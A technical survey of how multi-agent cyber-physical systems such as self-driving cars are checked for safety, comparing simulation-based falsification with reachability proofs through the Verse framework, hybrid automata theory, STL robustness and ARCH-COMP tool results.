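# Verifying multi-agent cyber-physical systems with simulation-based falsification and reachability proofs

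## Two kinds of evidence about systems of interacting machines

Two self-driving cars travel along a two-lane highway, one behind the other, and an engineer wants to know whether they can collide within the next 20 seconds. This is a small problem in the verification of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process and responds to it. Two cars are harder to check than one because each reacts to what it senses of the other. A lane change that is safe while the other car holds its course may be unsafe just after that car changes course. Engineers gather two kinds of evidence about such systems. They run simulations to search for a collision, or they try to prove that no collision is possible.

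*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) uses this highway as the running example for a Python framework that models such situations. The lanes run in parallel, 4 units apart, and the model describes each car's motion by its position along the road, its position across the road, its speed and its heading. A cruising car starts to move left if the other car is in its lane, between 6 and 8 units ahead, and the map has a lane to the left. Once it is far enough across, it goes back to cruising. The first car can start anywhere in a box 0.1 units long and 1.6 units wide, because nobody knows exactly where a real car will be.

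Each car here is an agent, meaning a vehicle, drone or robot with its own motion, sensors and decision rule. Programs that run on language models are also called agents, but they are a different subject. Each agent has a finite number of modes of behaviour, such as cruising and switching left. A trajectory describes how the whole system changes over time from one starting state and one set of inputs, so in this example it records both cars at every instant. The safety requirement might be that the cars always stay at least a car's length apart. The 20 seconds are the bounded horizon, the fixed length of time that a simulation or proof covers.

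The underlying mathematical model is the hybrid automaton, which combines continuous motion within modes with instantaneous switches between them. In Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's version, from *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, each mode has a differential equation for the motion and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays in that mode. Each switch has a guard, the condition under which it may happen, and a reset, which updates the state when it does.

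A system that may switch modes before it must can have infinitely many trajectories from a single starting state, even with no outside disturbance. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* illustrates this with a thermostat. While the heater is off, the temperature x falls from 20 degrees at the rate 0.1x. The heater may come on as soon as the temperature drops below 19, and must come on by the time it reaches 18, so it can switch on at any time between 0.51 and 1.05 time units after the start. Each switching time gives a different trajectory, and no finite number of simulations can cover them all.

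### The two problems and their answers

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan state both problems in the same notation. A model M takes a starting state x₀ from a permitted set X₀ and an input signal u, which gives the value of every outside influence at every moment. It returns an output signal y = M(x₀, u). A specification φ assigns true or false to each pair (u, y).

- Verification: prove that for all x₀ in X₀ and all permitted u, φ(u, M(x₀, u)) is true.
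- Falsification: show that for some x₀ in X₀ and some permitted u, φ(u, M(x₀, u)) is false.

For the two cars, X₀ holds the permitted starting positions and speeds, u might be the front car's braking over the 20 seconds, and φ is true when the cars keep their distance throughout. Each statement is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true of any given model, but it is difficult to find out which.

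Henzinger's older example, also with several machines, shows both kinds of answer briefly. A train signals its approach 1,000 metres from a level crossing and then travels at between 30 and 50 metres per second. A controller waits up to u seconds, where u is a fixed delay, before it orders the gate down, and the gate takes 10 seconds to close. The gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres, and Henzinger asks which delays guarantee this. If the delay can be as long as 10 seconds, a single run refutes the requirement. A train at a steady 50 metres per second covers the 990 metres in 19.8 seconds, when the gate still needs another 0.2 seconds to close. If the delay is at most 9 seconds, the gate closes at most 19 seconds after the signal, and no permitted train comes within 10 metres before 19.8 seconds. This proves the requirement for every run, including those nobody has simulated.

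The run with the late gate is a counterexample, a concrete trajectory of the model that violates the requirement. It shows that the model is unsafe, provided that the violation is larger than the simulator's numerical error. A proof shows that the model is safe if the proof method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe model safe. If the method only analyzes the model up to a time horizon, the proof establishes safety only up to that horizon.

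A failed search is much less informative. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe both procedures as best-effort searches, one for a counterexample and the other for a proof, and either can fail to find one. In a version of the highway example with invented numbers, the rear car gains 1 unit per second on the front car, and the starting gap can be anything from 5.9 to 20 units. The rule starts a lane change only when the gap is between 6 and 8 units, so a rear car that starts 5.95 units behind never changes lanes and hits the front car within 6 seconds. If all starting gaps of 6 units or more are safe, the dangerous gaps cover 0.1 of the 14.1 permitted units. A simulator that picks starting gaps at random then has a probability of about one half of missing all the dangerous ones in 100 runs.

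Better search methods use a robustness value, which measures how close a trajectory came to a violation, and would usually do better than random sampling. A search that finds no violation is still inconclusive, and so is a failed proof. The proof may have failed because the cars can collide, or because the method was too coarse to show that they can't.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) places falsification among validation methods with weaker guarantees than formal verification. That seems right when the search finds nothing, but if it finds a collision, the result is as conclusive about the model as any proof. It is also more useful to the engineer, who can replay the trajectory and see what went wrong.

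### Why no algorithm settles the question in general

No program can take any hybrid automaton and always stop with the right answer, safe or unsafe. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proves that reachability is undecidable in this sense even for automata whose variables are all clocks, apart from a single stopwatch (a clock that the automaton can pause).

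The proof relies on two-counter machines. These are simple programs with two whole-number counters, which they can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. Simple as they are, they can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell for every one of them whether it will ever halt. It is enough, then, to show that a hybrid automaton can imitate them. With more freedom in the rates than the stopwatch result allows, the imitation is easy to follow:

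1. Store a counter value n as x = 1/2ⁿ.
2. To add one, enter a mode in which x falls at rate 1 while a second variable y rises from 0 at rate 1/2. Leave the mode when x reaches 0. By then y equals half the old value of x, which is the code for n + 1.
3. To subtract one, let y rise at rate 2 instead.
4. To test for zero, check whether the stored value is 1.

If we label the mode that stands for "halt" unsafe, an algorithm that decided safety for all hybrid automata would also decide which of these programs halt, and no algorithm can do that.

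Mitra concludes in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis* that automatic safety verification is impossible for this class of models. That is true of the class as a whole, but many individual models are tractable. *Hybrid Automata* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1993), the paper that introduced the framework, offered two procedures that may run forever but give the correct answer whenever they stop. The procedures stopped on many of the examples tried in the paper.

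Another response is to restrict the models. Henzinger and colleagues gave an algorithm for initialised rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval, no guard compares two variables, and a variable takes a new value whenever its interval changes. Vehicles do not fit these restrictions, because braking changes the rate at which a car's position changes but does not make the position jump. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan note that reachability is undecidable even for systems without modes, if they are described by polynomial differential equations in three or more variables.

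One might expect a time limit to remove the difficulty, since the engineer only asked about 20 seconds. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011), in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, showed that a time limit alone is not enough. Time is continuous, so a finite stretch of it has room for any number of switches, and an automaton can fit an unlimited computation into it. Their results, together with the earlier ones, look like this:

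| Class of automaton | Reachability with no time limit | Reachability within a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (guards may compare two variables) | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Rectangular | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Rectangular, with no negative rates | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Initialised rectangular | Decidable | Decidable |

The time limit changes the answer in only one row, and that case requires a lot of computation. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proved that it is NEXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly.

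For more realistic dynamics, reachability becomes decidable again if the engineer also limits the number of switches and accepts a small error. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that does this for models with almost any function that occurs in practice. If the method returns "safe", the result is exact within the limits on time and switches. If it returns "δ-unsafe", the model would violate the requirement if the conditions in its description were loosened by some amount no larger than δ, a tolerance the user picks. A model that is safe by less than this margin may get either answer. Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat a δ-unsafe system as unsafe anyway, because every physical machine is subject to small disturbances. This argument is persuasive for two cars that miss each other by a millimetre,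 but less so if δ has to be large for the computation to finish.

Most reachability tools use a related workaround. Althoff, Frehse and Girard's *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* defines reachability analysis as computing the states that a system can reach from all initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan give three reasons why the obvious method, repeatedly adding the successors of the current set, fails: continuous motion has no natural single step, the sets become too complicated to store, and the repetition may never end.

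To keep the computation feasible, tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set built from simple shapes that contains the whole reachable set and usually more. They choose a time step and stop at the horizon. At 0.01 seconds per step, the two cars need 2,000 steps. If the over-approximation contains no collision, the model has none up to the horizon, because every real trajectory lies inside the set. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive. The collision may be real, or it may be a spurious alarm from a part of the set that no trajectory reaches.

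The time horizon also limits a proof, since one that covers 20 seconds doesn't establish what happens afterwards. To cover unlimited time, an engineer needs a set that provably contains the system's behaviour forever, and finding one often takes human insight. The shorter guarantee may be enough for a lane change, which is over in seconds, but it covers little of a drone's all-day patrol.

### From a theory of automata to two families of tools

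According to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, hybrid systems research began with computer scientists who studied automata that interact with physical processes and control theorists who added switching to their continuous models. The framework of 1993 and the undecidability results that followed, which Henzinger and colleagues first presented in 1995, led early researchers to ask which classes of automata an algorithm can handle. Since even very simple models turned out to be intractable in general, researchers gradually turned to algorithms that work on the models practitioners care about.

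Researchers built tools for both approaches. *Hybrid Systems Reachability Analysis*, a 2017 set of slides by Ábrahám, dates several programs that compute reachable sets: SpaceEx to 2011, Flow* to 2013 and CORA to 2015. It also lists S-TaLiRo, from 2011, which searches for violations by simulation. Simulation-based search drew on signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals over time. Manganaris and colleagues credit Maler and Nickovic with introducing it in 2004. Checking a requirement in this language can produce a number as well as a verdict, and a search can then try to lower that number.

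Tools from the two traditions still compete in separate categories at ARCH, a yearly workshop on applied verification. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on falsification covers the search tools. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics covers six tools on seven benchmark problems. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on linear dynamics lists only two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, compared with nine in the *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (2018). The number of entrants doesn't show whether the methods have got better or worse.

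Simulation and verification are less separate in daily use. The highway script of Li and colleagues ends with one call to simulate and one to verify, and both use the same scenario, time step and horizon of 20.

An engineer with such a scenario would sensibly start by writing down the agents, their sensors and the requirement, since an error in any of these undermines the later analysis. The next step is simulation, which takes relatively little computation and may find a counterexample before the engineer tries to prove a false claim, although the search gets harder as agents are added. Once simulation stops finding violations, reachability analysis can try to prove that none occur up to the time horizon. This takes more computation when there are more agents or when the controllers contain neural networks. If neither method is enough alone, the engineer can use the results of each to guide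 the other. Both methods analyze a model, so the engineer still has to check that the real cars behave as the model does.

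## Describing the agents, their sensors and the safety requirement

Verse uses one description of a scenario for both simulation and safety proofs. The engineer writes each agent's decision rule in Python, chooses a map and a sensor, and supplies a simulator for the agents' motion. Verse builds a hybrid automaton from these parts. If the engineer instead wrote a program for the simulator and a separate automaton for the proof tool, the two might disagree without anyone noticing.

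Li and colleagues introduced Verse in 2023 and explained that its parser turns the `if` statements in a decision rule into possible mode switches. The condition becomes the guard, and the assignments under it become the new mode and the reset. Decision rules therefore look like Python but behave differently when two conditions hold at once. Python would run both blocks in order, and the second could overwrite the first, whereas Verse follows both as separate possibilities. In one of the 2023 examples, a drone on the middle of three stacked tracks comes close to another drone and may dodge up or down. A single call to `simulate` produces both flights.

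### The highway, part by part

Each car on the two-lane highway has two modes and four continuous variables: x (position along the road), y (position across it), v (speed) and θ (heading). The internal mode is the car's current manoeuvre (Cruise, SwitchLeft or SwitchRight). The track mode is the kind of path the map has assigned to the car.

A track is a reference path, which Li and colleagues define as a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to positions on the map. The right-hand lane is the track (100s, 0) and the left-hand lane is (100s, 4), where s runs from 0 to 1. A lane change can begin anywhere, so the map also contains infinitely many diagonal tracks, such as the one from (10, 0) to (14, 4). Because an automaton can't have a separate mode for each track, the map groups them into four track modes: T0 and T1 for the two lanes, M01 for every path from the right lane to the left,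 and M10 for every path back. Given a track mode and a position, the map returns one track. For M01, it returns the track from (10, 0) to (14, 4) both for a car at (10, 0) and for a car already halfway across at (12, 2).

The decision rule picks a new internal mode, and the map's next-mode function turns that choice into a track mode:

| Current track mode | Current internal mode | New internal mode | New track mode |
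|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Cruise | SwitchLeft | M01 |
| T1 | Cruise | SwitchRight | M10 |
| T0 or M10 | Any | Cruise | T0 |
| T1 or M01 | Any | Cruise | T1 |

The function is partial, meaning it has no value for any other combination, and Verse forbids the corresponding switches. For example, a car in the right-hand lane can't switch right, because there is no lane there. A car on M01 can only continue to T1, so no car in this model abandons a lane change and returns to its old lane. Real drivers sometimes do, and a proof about this map wouldn't cover those cases.

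### What a car can observe

Each agent in Verse observes the others only through a sensor, a function that takes the state of the whole scenario and returns a set of possible observations. A perfect sensor returns a single observation, while a sensor that can only place another car between 10 and 12 metres away returns every distance in that range. A car can switch modes if at least one observation in the set satisfies the guard.

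Under this definition, sensor noise can change an agent's decision. In one experiment, Li and colleagues add up to 0.5 metres of error, in either direction, to the perceived positions of other vehicles. The highway rule lets a car start to change lanes at a gap of 6 to 8 units, taken here as metres. With the noisy sensor, a true gap of 8.4 metres can look like 7.9, and a true gap of 5.6 can look like 6.1. The car can therefore start to change lanes at any true gap between 5.5 and 8.5 metres, a range 3 metres wide instead of 2.

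Suppose the car changes lanes as soon as its sensor reading allows. As it closes in from behind, a perfect sensor triggers the lane change at a gap of 8 metres, while a sensor with up to 0.5 metres of error may trigger it anywhere between 8.5 and 7.5 metres. A proof has to follow the car from all of these starting points, so the computed set of positions gets wider. Verse covers them by enlarging the other cars' computed positions by 0.5 metres each way when it checks a guard. The resulting proof holds for any noise within that bound, but no longer applies if the real error exceeds it even once.

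### From the parts to one automaton

Because the engineer writes the rule, the sensor and the map separately, they may not fit together. Verse checks two conditions when it assembles a scenario:

- Input/output compatibility: the sensor must supply every variable that the decision rule reads. A rule that tests the other car's speed fails this check if the sensor supplies only the distance.
- Map compatibility: the agent and the map must use the same position variables, and the map must allow every mode the agent can take. For every switch in the rule, the next-mode function must also have a value, and that value must be the track mode the rule assigns. A rule that tries to switch right from T0 fails.

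If every agent passes, a theorem in the 2026 paper guarantees that the runs of the scenario correspond exactly to the executions of its automaton, so the scenario is safe if and only if the automaton is. A run describes the agents separately. Each moves according to its own simulator for a step of length δ, and then one of them makes an observation and switches mode. An execution describes the same behaviour as a path of a single large automaton. The proof concatenates the agents' variables to form the automaton's state, then shows that every step meets the same conditions in both descriptions.

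The theorem applies only to runs in which agents switch at the ends of fixed-length steps, whereas a real car may switch at any moment. Taken literally, the definition also requires exactly one agent to switch at the end of every step except the last, which excludes a car that cruises for a while. This looks like a slip, since one test in the same paper runs for 500 steps without a switch. The theorem covers the mathematical translation but not the parser that carries it out, so a bug in the parser could still produce the wrong automaton.

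Two agents may be ready to switch at the same instant. The automaton moves only one agent at a time, so Verse explores both orders, with no time passing between the two moves. Li and colleagues prove that both orders give the same result as a joint move if neither agent's reset changes a variable the other observes, and they report that this condition holds in all their experiments. If a reset does change such a variable, the two orders can lead to different states.

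However, the condition is too weak for rules that read another agent's track mode, as the highway rule does, because a switch changes the track mode even if the reset leaves the position unchanged. For example, two drones on the middle track might each have the rule "dodge if another drone is close on my track". If one dodges first, the other is alone on its track and stays there. But if both decide at the same instant from the same observation, they may both dodge upward and meet again. A proof that considers only the two orders in which one drone switches before the other doesn't rule this out. An engineer can avoid the problem by having the rule infer the other drone's track from its position, which doesn't change during the switch.

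### Writing a requirement worth proving

Verse takes safety requirements as `assert` statements. For two cars that must stay 1 metre apart, the statement could be:

```
assert not (-1 < ego.x - other.x < 1 and -1 < ego.y - other.y < 1)
```

Here "ego" is the car whose rule contains the statement. The statement requires that |x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≥ 1 or |y₁(t) − y₂(t)| ≥ 1 at every time t up to the horizon. Li and colleagues describe their requirement for cars in words as a separation of at least 1 metre in both x and y. Read literally, that replaces the "or" with "and", so any two cars in the same lane would violate it because their y positions are nearly equal. Their published assertion for drones has the form shown here, with a third coordinate.

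A correct proof of this assertion can still be worthless if the required distance is too small. The variables x and y locate a single point on each car. If that point is the centre and each car is 4.5 metres long, two cars in one lane with their centres 2 metres apart satisfy the assertion although they have already crashed. If the required distance is too large, the assertion fails even when the cars are safe. The lanes are 4 metres apart, so a required straight-line separation of 5 metres is violated whenever one car passes another.

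The starting set can also be too small. In an early two-car script from Verse's code repository, the front car starts at exactly x = 10 and speed 0.5, and the rear car starts between x = 0 and x = 0.1 at a speed of exactly 1. A safe verdict for this starting set does not cover a rear car travelling at 1.1.

The same script shows how too short a horizon can make a proof useless. The gap starts between 9.9 and 10 units and shrinks by 0.5 per time unit, so it takes at least 3.8 time units to reach 8, where the highway rule would start a lane change. A proof with a horizon of 3 would establish only that two cars don't collide before they interact. Even a horizon of 17 would be too short. A rear car with no avoidance rule, driving straight ahead, takes at least 17.8 time units to come within 1 unit of the front car, so it would get the same safe verdict. A simple check is to delete the avoidance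 rule and run the verification again. If the verdict is still "safe", the original proof doesn't show that the rule works.

A listing in the 2023 paper contains a dodging rule that can never take effect. It counts two drones as close only if their difference in x is both below −4 and above 4, which is impossible. The drones in the paper's figures do dodge, so the experiments must have used a different version.

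A requirement can also omit a danger. Li and colleagues used Verse to check three drones against two assertions, one requiring the drones to stay separated and one requiring them to stay out of a box-shaped region. The drone with the avoidance rule moved down and kept its distance from the others, but it entered the forbidden region. Verse would have reported the scenario as safe if it had checked only the separation assertion.

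### The same cars on a different road

The verification result can depend on the map as much as on the requirement. Li and colleagues put three cars on a map with three straight parallel lanes. One car changes lanes to avoid others, and the other two stay in their lanes at constant speed. Verse proved that the cars stay at least 1 metre apart. When the researchers changed one line of the script to select a map with three curved lanes, Verse reported a possible violation after the first car merges left.

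The alarm may be spurious, but a curve could plausibly break a rule that works on a straight road. The highway rule measures the gap as a difference in x and ends a lane change when y reaches 2.5. Both tests assume a road that runs along the x axis with lanes 4 units apart. An engineer who reuses a decision rule on a new map therefore needs a new proof, even if the rule passes both compatibility checks.

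On the curved map with a perfect sensor, Verse explored four combinations of modes before the assertion failed. Adding 0.5 metres of sensor noise made it fail in the first combination. This is odd, because noise affects when a car switches modes but not how it moves before its first switch. Perhaps Verse also evaluates the assertion on the perceived positions, since engineers write assertions inside the decision rule. If so, the noise effectively increases the required separation from 1 metre to 1.5 metres.

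### What Verse cannot express

In a Verse scenario, agents influence each other only through mode switches. Between switches, each agent's motion depends on its own state alone. Adaptive cruise control doesn't fit this model because it continuously adjusts a car's acceleration to the gap ahead. Li and colleagues give a similar example, a controller for a line of vehicles that feeds a neighbour's position directly into the equations of motion.

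An engineer could approximate such a controller with frequent switches. At each switch, the reset would set the car's acceleration based on the gap, and the car would hold that acceleration until the next switch. This could make the analysis very imprecise. Li and colleagues tried a similar pattern on a single system whose controller runs 100 times a second. After one simulated second, the computed set was 87 times larger than when they put the sampling inside the simulator, and the analysis took 16 times as long.

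Learned perception is the other main gap. The 0.5-metre bound is the same everywhere, but a camera system based on a neural network may make larger errors in rain, in low sun or at long range. Verse's definition of a sensor allows the bound to depend on the state, so it could grow with distance, but the state in these scenarios does not include lighting or weather. It is also hard to find a bound that a neural network never exceeds. Li and colleagues plan to add perception contracts, which limit the errors of a learned component under stated conditions.

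### Hand-written automata and languages for testing

Without a tool like Verse, the engineer has to supply the automaton directly. To compare Verse with JuliaReach, Li and colleagues had to produce one automaton that combined all the agents. For two cars changing lanes on a three-lane map, they used a program to generate the automaton, which had 11,025 modes and 122,580 transitions.

They also had to add some of the logic by hand, including urgency, the requirement that a car switch as soon as its guard holds. When they left urgency out of the lane-change model, JuliaReach correctly found a collision, because the automaton then allowed a car never to change lanes. Li and colleagues say Verse's translation supplies urgency automatically. But in the proof of their theorem, every mode has the invariant "true", which doesn't force a car to switch. An engineer whose safety argument depends on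 a prompt lane change should check how the tool treats this case.

A hand-written model can support a stronger result than Verse's proofs, which hold only up to a time horizon. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) models a highway car with a neural network controller and proves that it never collides, however long the trip. KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks a proof while a person guides it. Li and colleagues point out that theorem provers require considerable expertise.

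Scenario languages for testing instead give up proof for realism. The best known in this literature is Scenic. A scenario in Scenic consists of a probability distribution over starting scenes and a behaviour for each agent. In *Scenic* (2020), the main paper on the language, all the behaviours run in parallel, and Scenic sends the agents' actions to a simulator at each time step. A program in *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) has a car follow its lane until within a trigger distance of the car under test, and then cut in. This rule resembles Verse's lane-change rule, but Scenic only executes it, and each run produces one trajectory. Because no tool has to extract an automaton, the car under test can contain almost anything. According to *ScenicRules* (2026), Scenic works with the driving simulators CARLA and MetaDrive and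 can test a perception system, a planner or a complete self-driving system.

Assertions in Verse look like `require` statements in Scenic but work differently. A false assertion means that the scenario may be unsafe, while a false `require` statement causes the program to reject the simulation, as Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* explains. An engineer who copied the separation requirement into a `require` statement would therefore discard the runs that end in a collision.

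The industry standard, OpenSCENARIO, comes from the standards body ASAM. *VAST* (2026) describes OpenSCENARIO 1.x as a format for single, fully specified scenarios, while version 2.0 lets the engineer state constraints that many scenarios can satisfy. ASAM's *Semantics* defines a scenario by the traces it accepts but does not specify how a tool should choose the next step, so two simulators can follow the standard and still produce different runs from the same file.

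Testing languages also suit statistical requirements. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) consider a regulator who requires a car to keep a minimum distance in at least a given percentage of cases, with a given level of confidence. They extend Scenic to combine simulation results with formal proofs about individual components. They also argue that Verse and KeYmaera X have limited ability to represent complex environments and learned components, and the limitations that Li and colleagues list largely support this.

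Estimates of this kind also have errors. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulated short road segments separately and combined the results to predict how a neural network driver would perform on longer routes. One requirement forbade driving below a set speed for more than three steps in a row. For a straight road followed by an intersection, they estimated that the driver would meet this requirement 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.5% in 1,000 simulations of the whole route. Most of their 28 comparisons were similarly close, but in one the gap reached 11.6 percentage points. The researchers attribute that gap to a mismatch between the states in which cars left one segment and the states in which simulations of the next segment began.

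## Searching for a violation by simulation

The robustness value of a requirement in signal temporal logic (STL) can guide the search for a violation. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative if the trajectory violates it, and its size is the margin of satisfaction or violation. A simulation that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" gives the search no direction, because the result is the same whether the cars missed each other by a metre or by a kilometre.

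### From a requirement to a number

An STL formula starts from comparisons such as speed ≤ 120 and joins them with "not", "and" and "or". It also has operators for time. G[a,b] means "always between a and b seconds from now", and F[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b seconds from now". Both are special cases of a more general operator, "until". Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the usual rules for the robustness value ρ:

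- A comparison h ≥ 0 has the value of h at that moment, so speed ≤ 120 has the value 120 − speed.
- "Not φ" has the value −ρ(φ).
- "φ₁ and φ₂" has the smaller of the two values, and "φ₁ or φ₂" has the larger.
- G[a,b] φ has the smallest value that φ takes in the time window, and F[a,b] φ has the largest.

The separation requirement for the two highway cars was that they stay at least 1 metre apart, along the road or across it, at every moment. By these rules, its robustness value is the minimum over time of max(|x₁ − x₂| − 1, |y₁ − y₂| − 1). If one car follows the other down the middle of the same lane and the smallest gap is 3 metres, the value is max(2, −1) = 2.

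Falsification is now the problem of minimising ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over all permitted starting states x₀ and input signals u. The search doesn't have to find the minimum, since any pair (x₀, u) that gives a value below zero is a counterexample.

The field's standard example is a Simulink model of a car with an automatic transmission. Its inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and its outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear. The car starts at rest. Requirement AT1 is G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120), so the robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

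Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues simulate 50 seconds and describe each input with ten numbers. Seven are throttle values at evenly spaced times, about 8.3 seconds apart, and three are brake values, 25 seconds apart. A smooth curve joins them. They compare two inputs, neither of which uses the brake:

| Throttle at the seven control points | Top speed in the first 20 seconds | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
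| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | about +0.4 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120.2 | about −0.2 |

The second input is a counterexample. The first does not violate the requirement because its third control point is at 16.7 seconds and its fourth at 25, so the throttle is already closing when the 20 seconds end. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, which the requirement allows. Even full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so a counterexample has to keep the throttle almost fully open for almost all of the 20 seconds.

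### Choosing the shape of the inputs

Describing the inputs with ten numbers makes the search manageable, but it excludes most of what a driver could do with two pedals, possibly including the inputs that cause a failure. Another requirement on the same model, AT51, is that the transmission must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into that gear. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for this requirement under two sets of rules. In the first, each team chose the shape of its input signals. In the second, every input was piecewise constant and could jump at most once every 5 seconds.

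Part-X, a search method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, found no violation in ten trials with smooth curves. With jumps, it found one in every trial, after 13 simulations on average. Uniform random search found a violation in one of ten trials with smooth curves and in all ten with jumps. An engineer who had tried only smooth curves might have concluded that the gearbox was fine.

A finer input grid would help, but with one control point per second for each pedal, the search would have about a hundred unknowns instead of ten. Some of those unknowns would also be useless. In the AT1 example, changing the last two throttle values can't affect the result because they affect the car only after 25 seconds. FalStar, which Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*, starts with few control points and extreme values, then gradually moves to finer inputs. This works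 well if the failure has a simple cause.

### Choosing how to search

Uniform random search picks each input without looking at earlier results. It is a useful baseline, and more elaborate methods don't always beat it.

Most other methods follow a loop that Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) set out in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. The tool proposes an input based on all the inputs and robustness values so far, simulates it, and repeats until the value is negative or the budget runs out. The methods differ in how they propose the next input:

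- Hill climbing tries variations on the inputs with the lowest values so far. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input in order to escape a dead end. CMA-ES draws a whole batch at a time and shifts the next batch towards the best of the last one.
- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness value of untried inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates an input that looks promising or about which little is known.
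- Surrogate-based search learns a cheap substitute for the simulator. ARIsTEO, which targets models that take hours per run, searches the surrogate for a violation and then replays it on the original. If the original doesn't fail, ARIsTEO adds the result to its data and improves the surrogate. A surrogate can also be simple enough for reachability analysis to guide the search.
- Tree search divides the problem into a sequence of choices and spends more simulations on the branches that have done well. FalStar builds the input one time segment after another, while ForeSee uses its tree to choose which part of the requirement to attack.

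A search usually stops at the first violation, since the engineer then has something to fix. The limit on the number of simulations is harder to set, because nothing in the loop shows how close an unsuccessful search is to succeeding. Even when the search has found a robustness value as low as 0.4, the system may be unable to reach zero. The ARCH organisers allowed 300 simulations per trial in 2021, removed the limit in 2022 to learn more about how hard the benchmarks were, and now allow 1,500.

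### When the number misleads the search

Hill climbing depends on small changes in the input producing small, informative changes in the robustness value. The transmission's gear is always 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the robustness value for requirements about gears is constant over large regions of inputs. Ernst and Fejlek (2024) found in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* that, on one such requirement, CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately because none of the neighbouring inputs changed the value.

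Mixed units cause a different failure. Zhang and colleagues consider the requirement that, for 30 seconds, the car's speed must be above 20 whenever the engine speed is above 4,000 rpm. At each moment the margin is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). To violate the requirement, the search has to find a moment when the engine speed is above 4,000 rpm and the car's speed is 20 or less. If the engine is at 3,000 rpm, the margin is max(1000, −10) at a car speed of 10 and max(1000, 70) at a car speed of 90. Both are 1,000, so the margin doesn't steer the search toward low car speeds. If the engineer expresses engine speed in revolutions per hour, the first term becomes 60,000 and hides even larger differences in car speed, although the car and the requirement are the same.

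Their method never compares the two margins. It treats the parts of the requirement like slot machines with unknown payouts, choosing one part at a time and trying to lower its margin. It favours parts on which hill climbing has recently made progress, measured relative to each part's own scale. They report that changing the units then makes almost no difference.

Adding a clause to a requirement can hinder the search just as much. Ernst and Fejlek started CMA-ES from 50 random inputs on a requirement about engine speed, and only 12 runs had found a violation after 2,500 simulations. When they used "and" to add a condition on the car's speed, none of the 50 runs succeeded, even though any input that violates the first requirement also violates the combined one. The margin for "and" is the smaller of the two conditions' margins. Car-speed margins are in the tens and engine-speed margins are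 in the thousands, so the search was probably trying to violate the wrong condition, the one on car speed, most of the time.

Ernst and Fejlek propose searching for varied outputs instead of using robustness. Their algorithm picks a random target output, finds the earlier run whose output came closest to it, perturbs that run's input and simulates again. Runs with unusual outputs are closest to more of the targets, so the algorithm perturbs their inputs more often.

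### The 2026 competition

ARCH allows a limited direct comparison of the tools. Eight tools took part in its falsification category in 2026. Each team ran its tool on its own machines, ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The teams submitted the inputs they had found, and the organisers replayed those inputs where their validation software supported the model.

In one benchmark, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and during the replays the validator rejected several of ARIsTEO's inputs because they reached exactly that value. The original inputs were slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them up. Some of FalCAuN's counterexamples also failed, because the tool checks requirements only at separate points in time and its results can be wrong for the times in between.

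The table shows the average number of simulations needed to find a violation with piecewise-constant inputs. If fewer than ten trials succeeded, the number of successes is in brackets, and the average leaves out the failed trials. AT54 is the gear requirement for fourth gear. AT6b says that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. CC5 is an artificial requirement on the gaps in a line of five cars, where the search controls only the first car.

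| Tool | AT1 | AT54 | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | none found | 47.9 | 472.2 | 37.4 |
| ARIsTEO (surrogate) | none found | 31.4 | 981.8 (4) | 33.4 |
| ForeSee (tree search) | 472.6 (8) | 40.4 | 252.4 | 52.2 |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 30.7 | 23.3 | 53.3 | 4.5 |
| GLLMPro (language model) | 1 | 161 | 316.7 (9) | 250.9 (7) |
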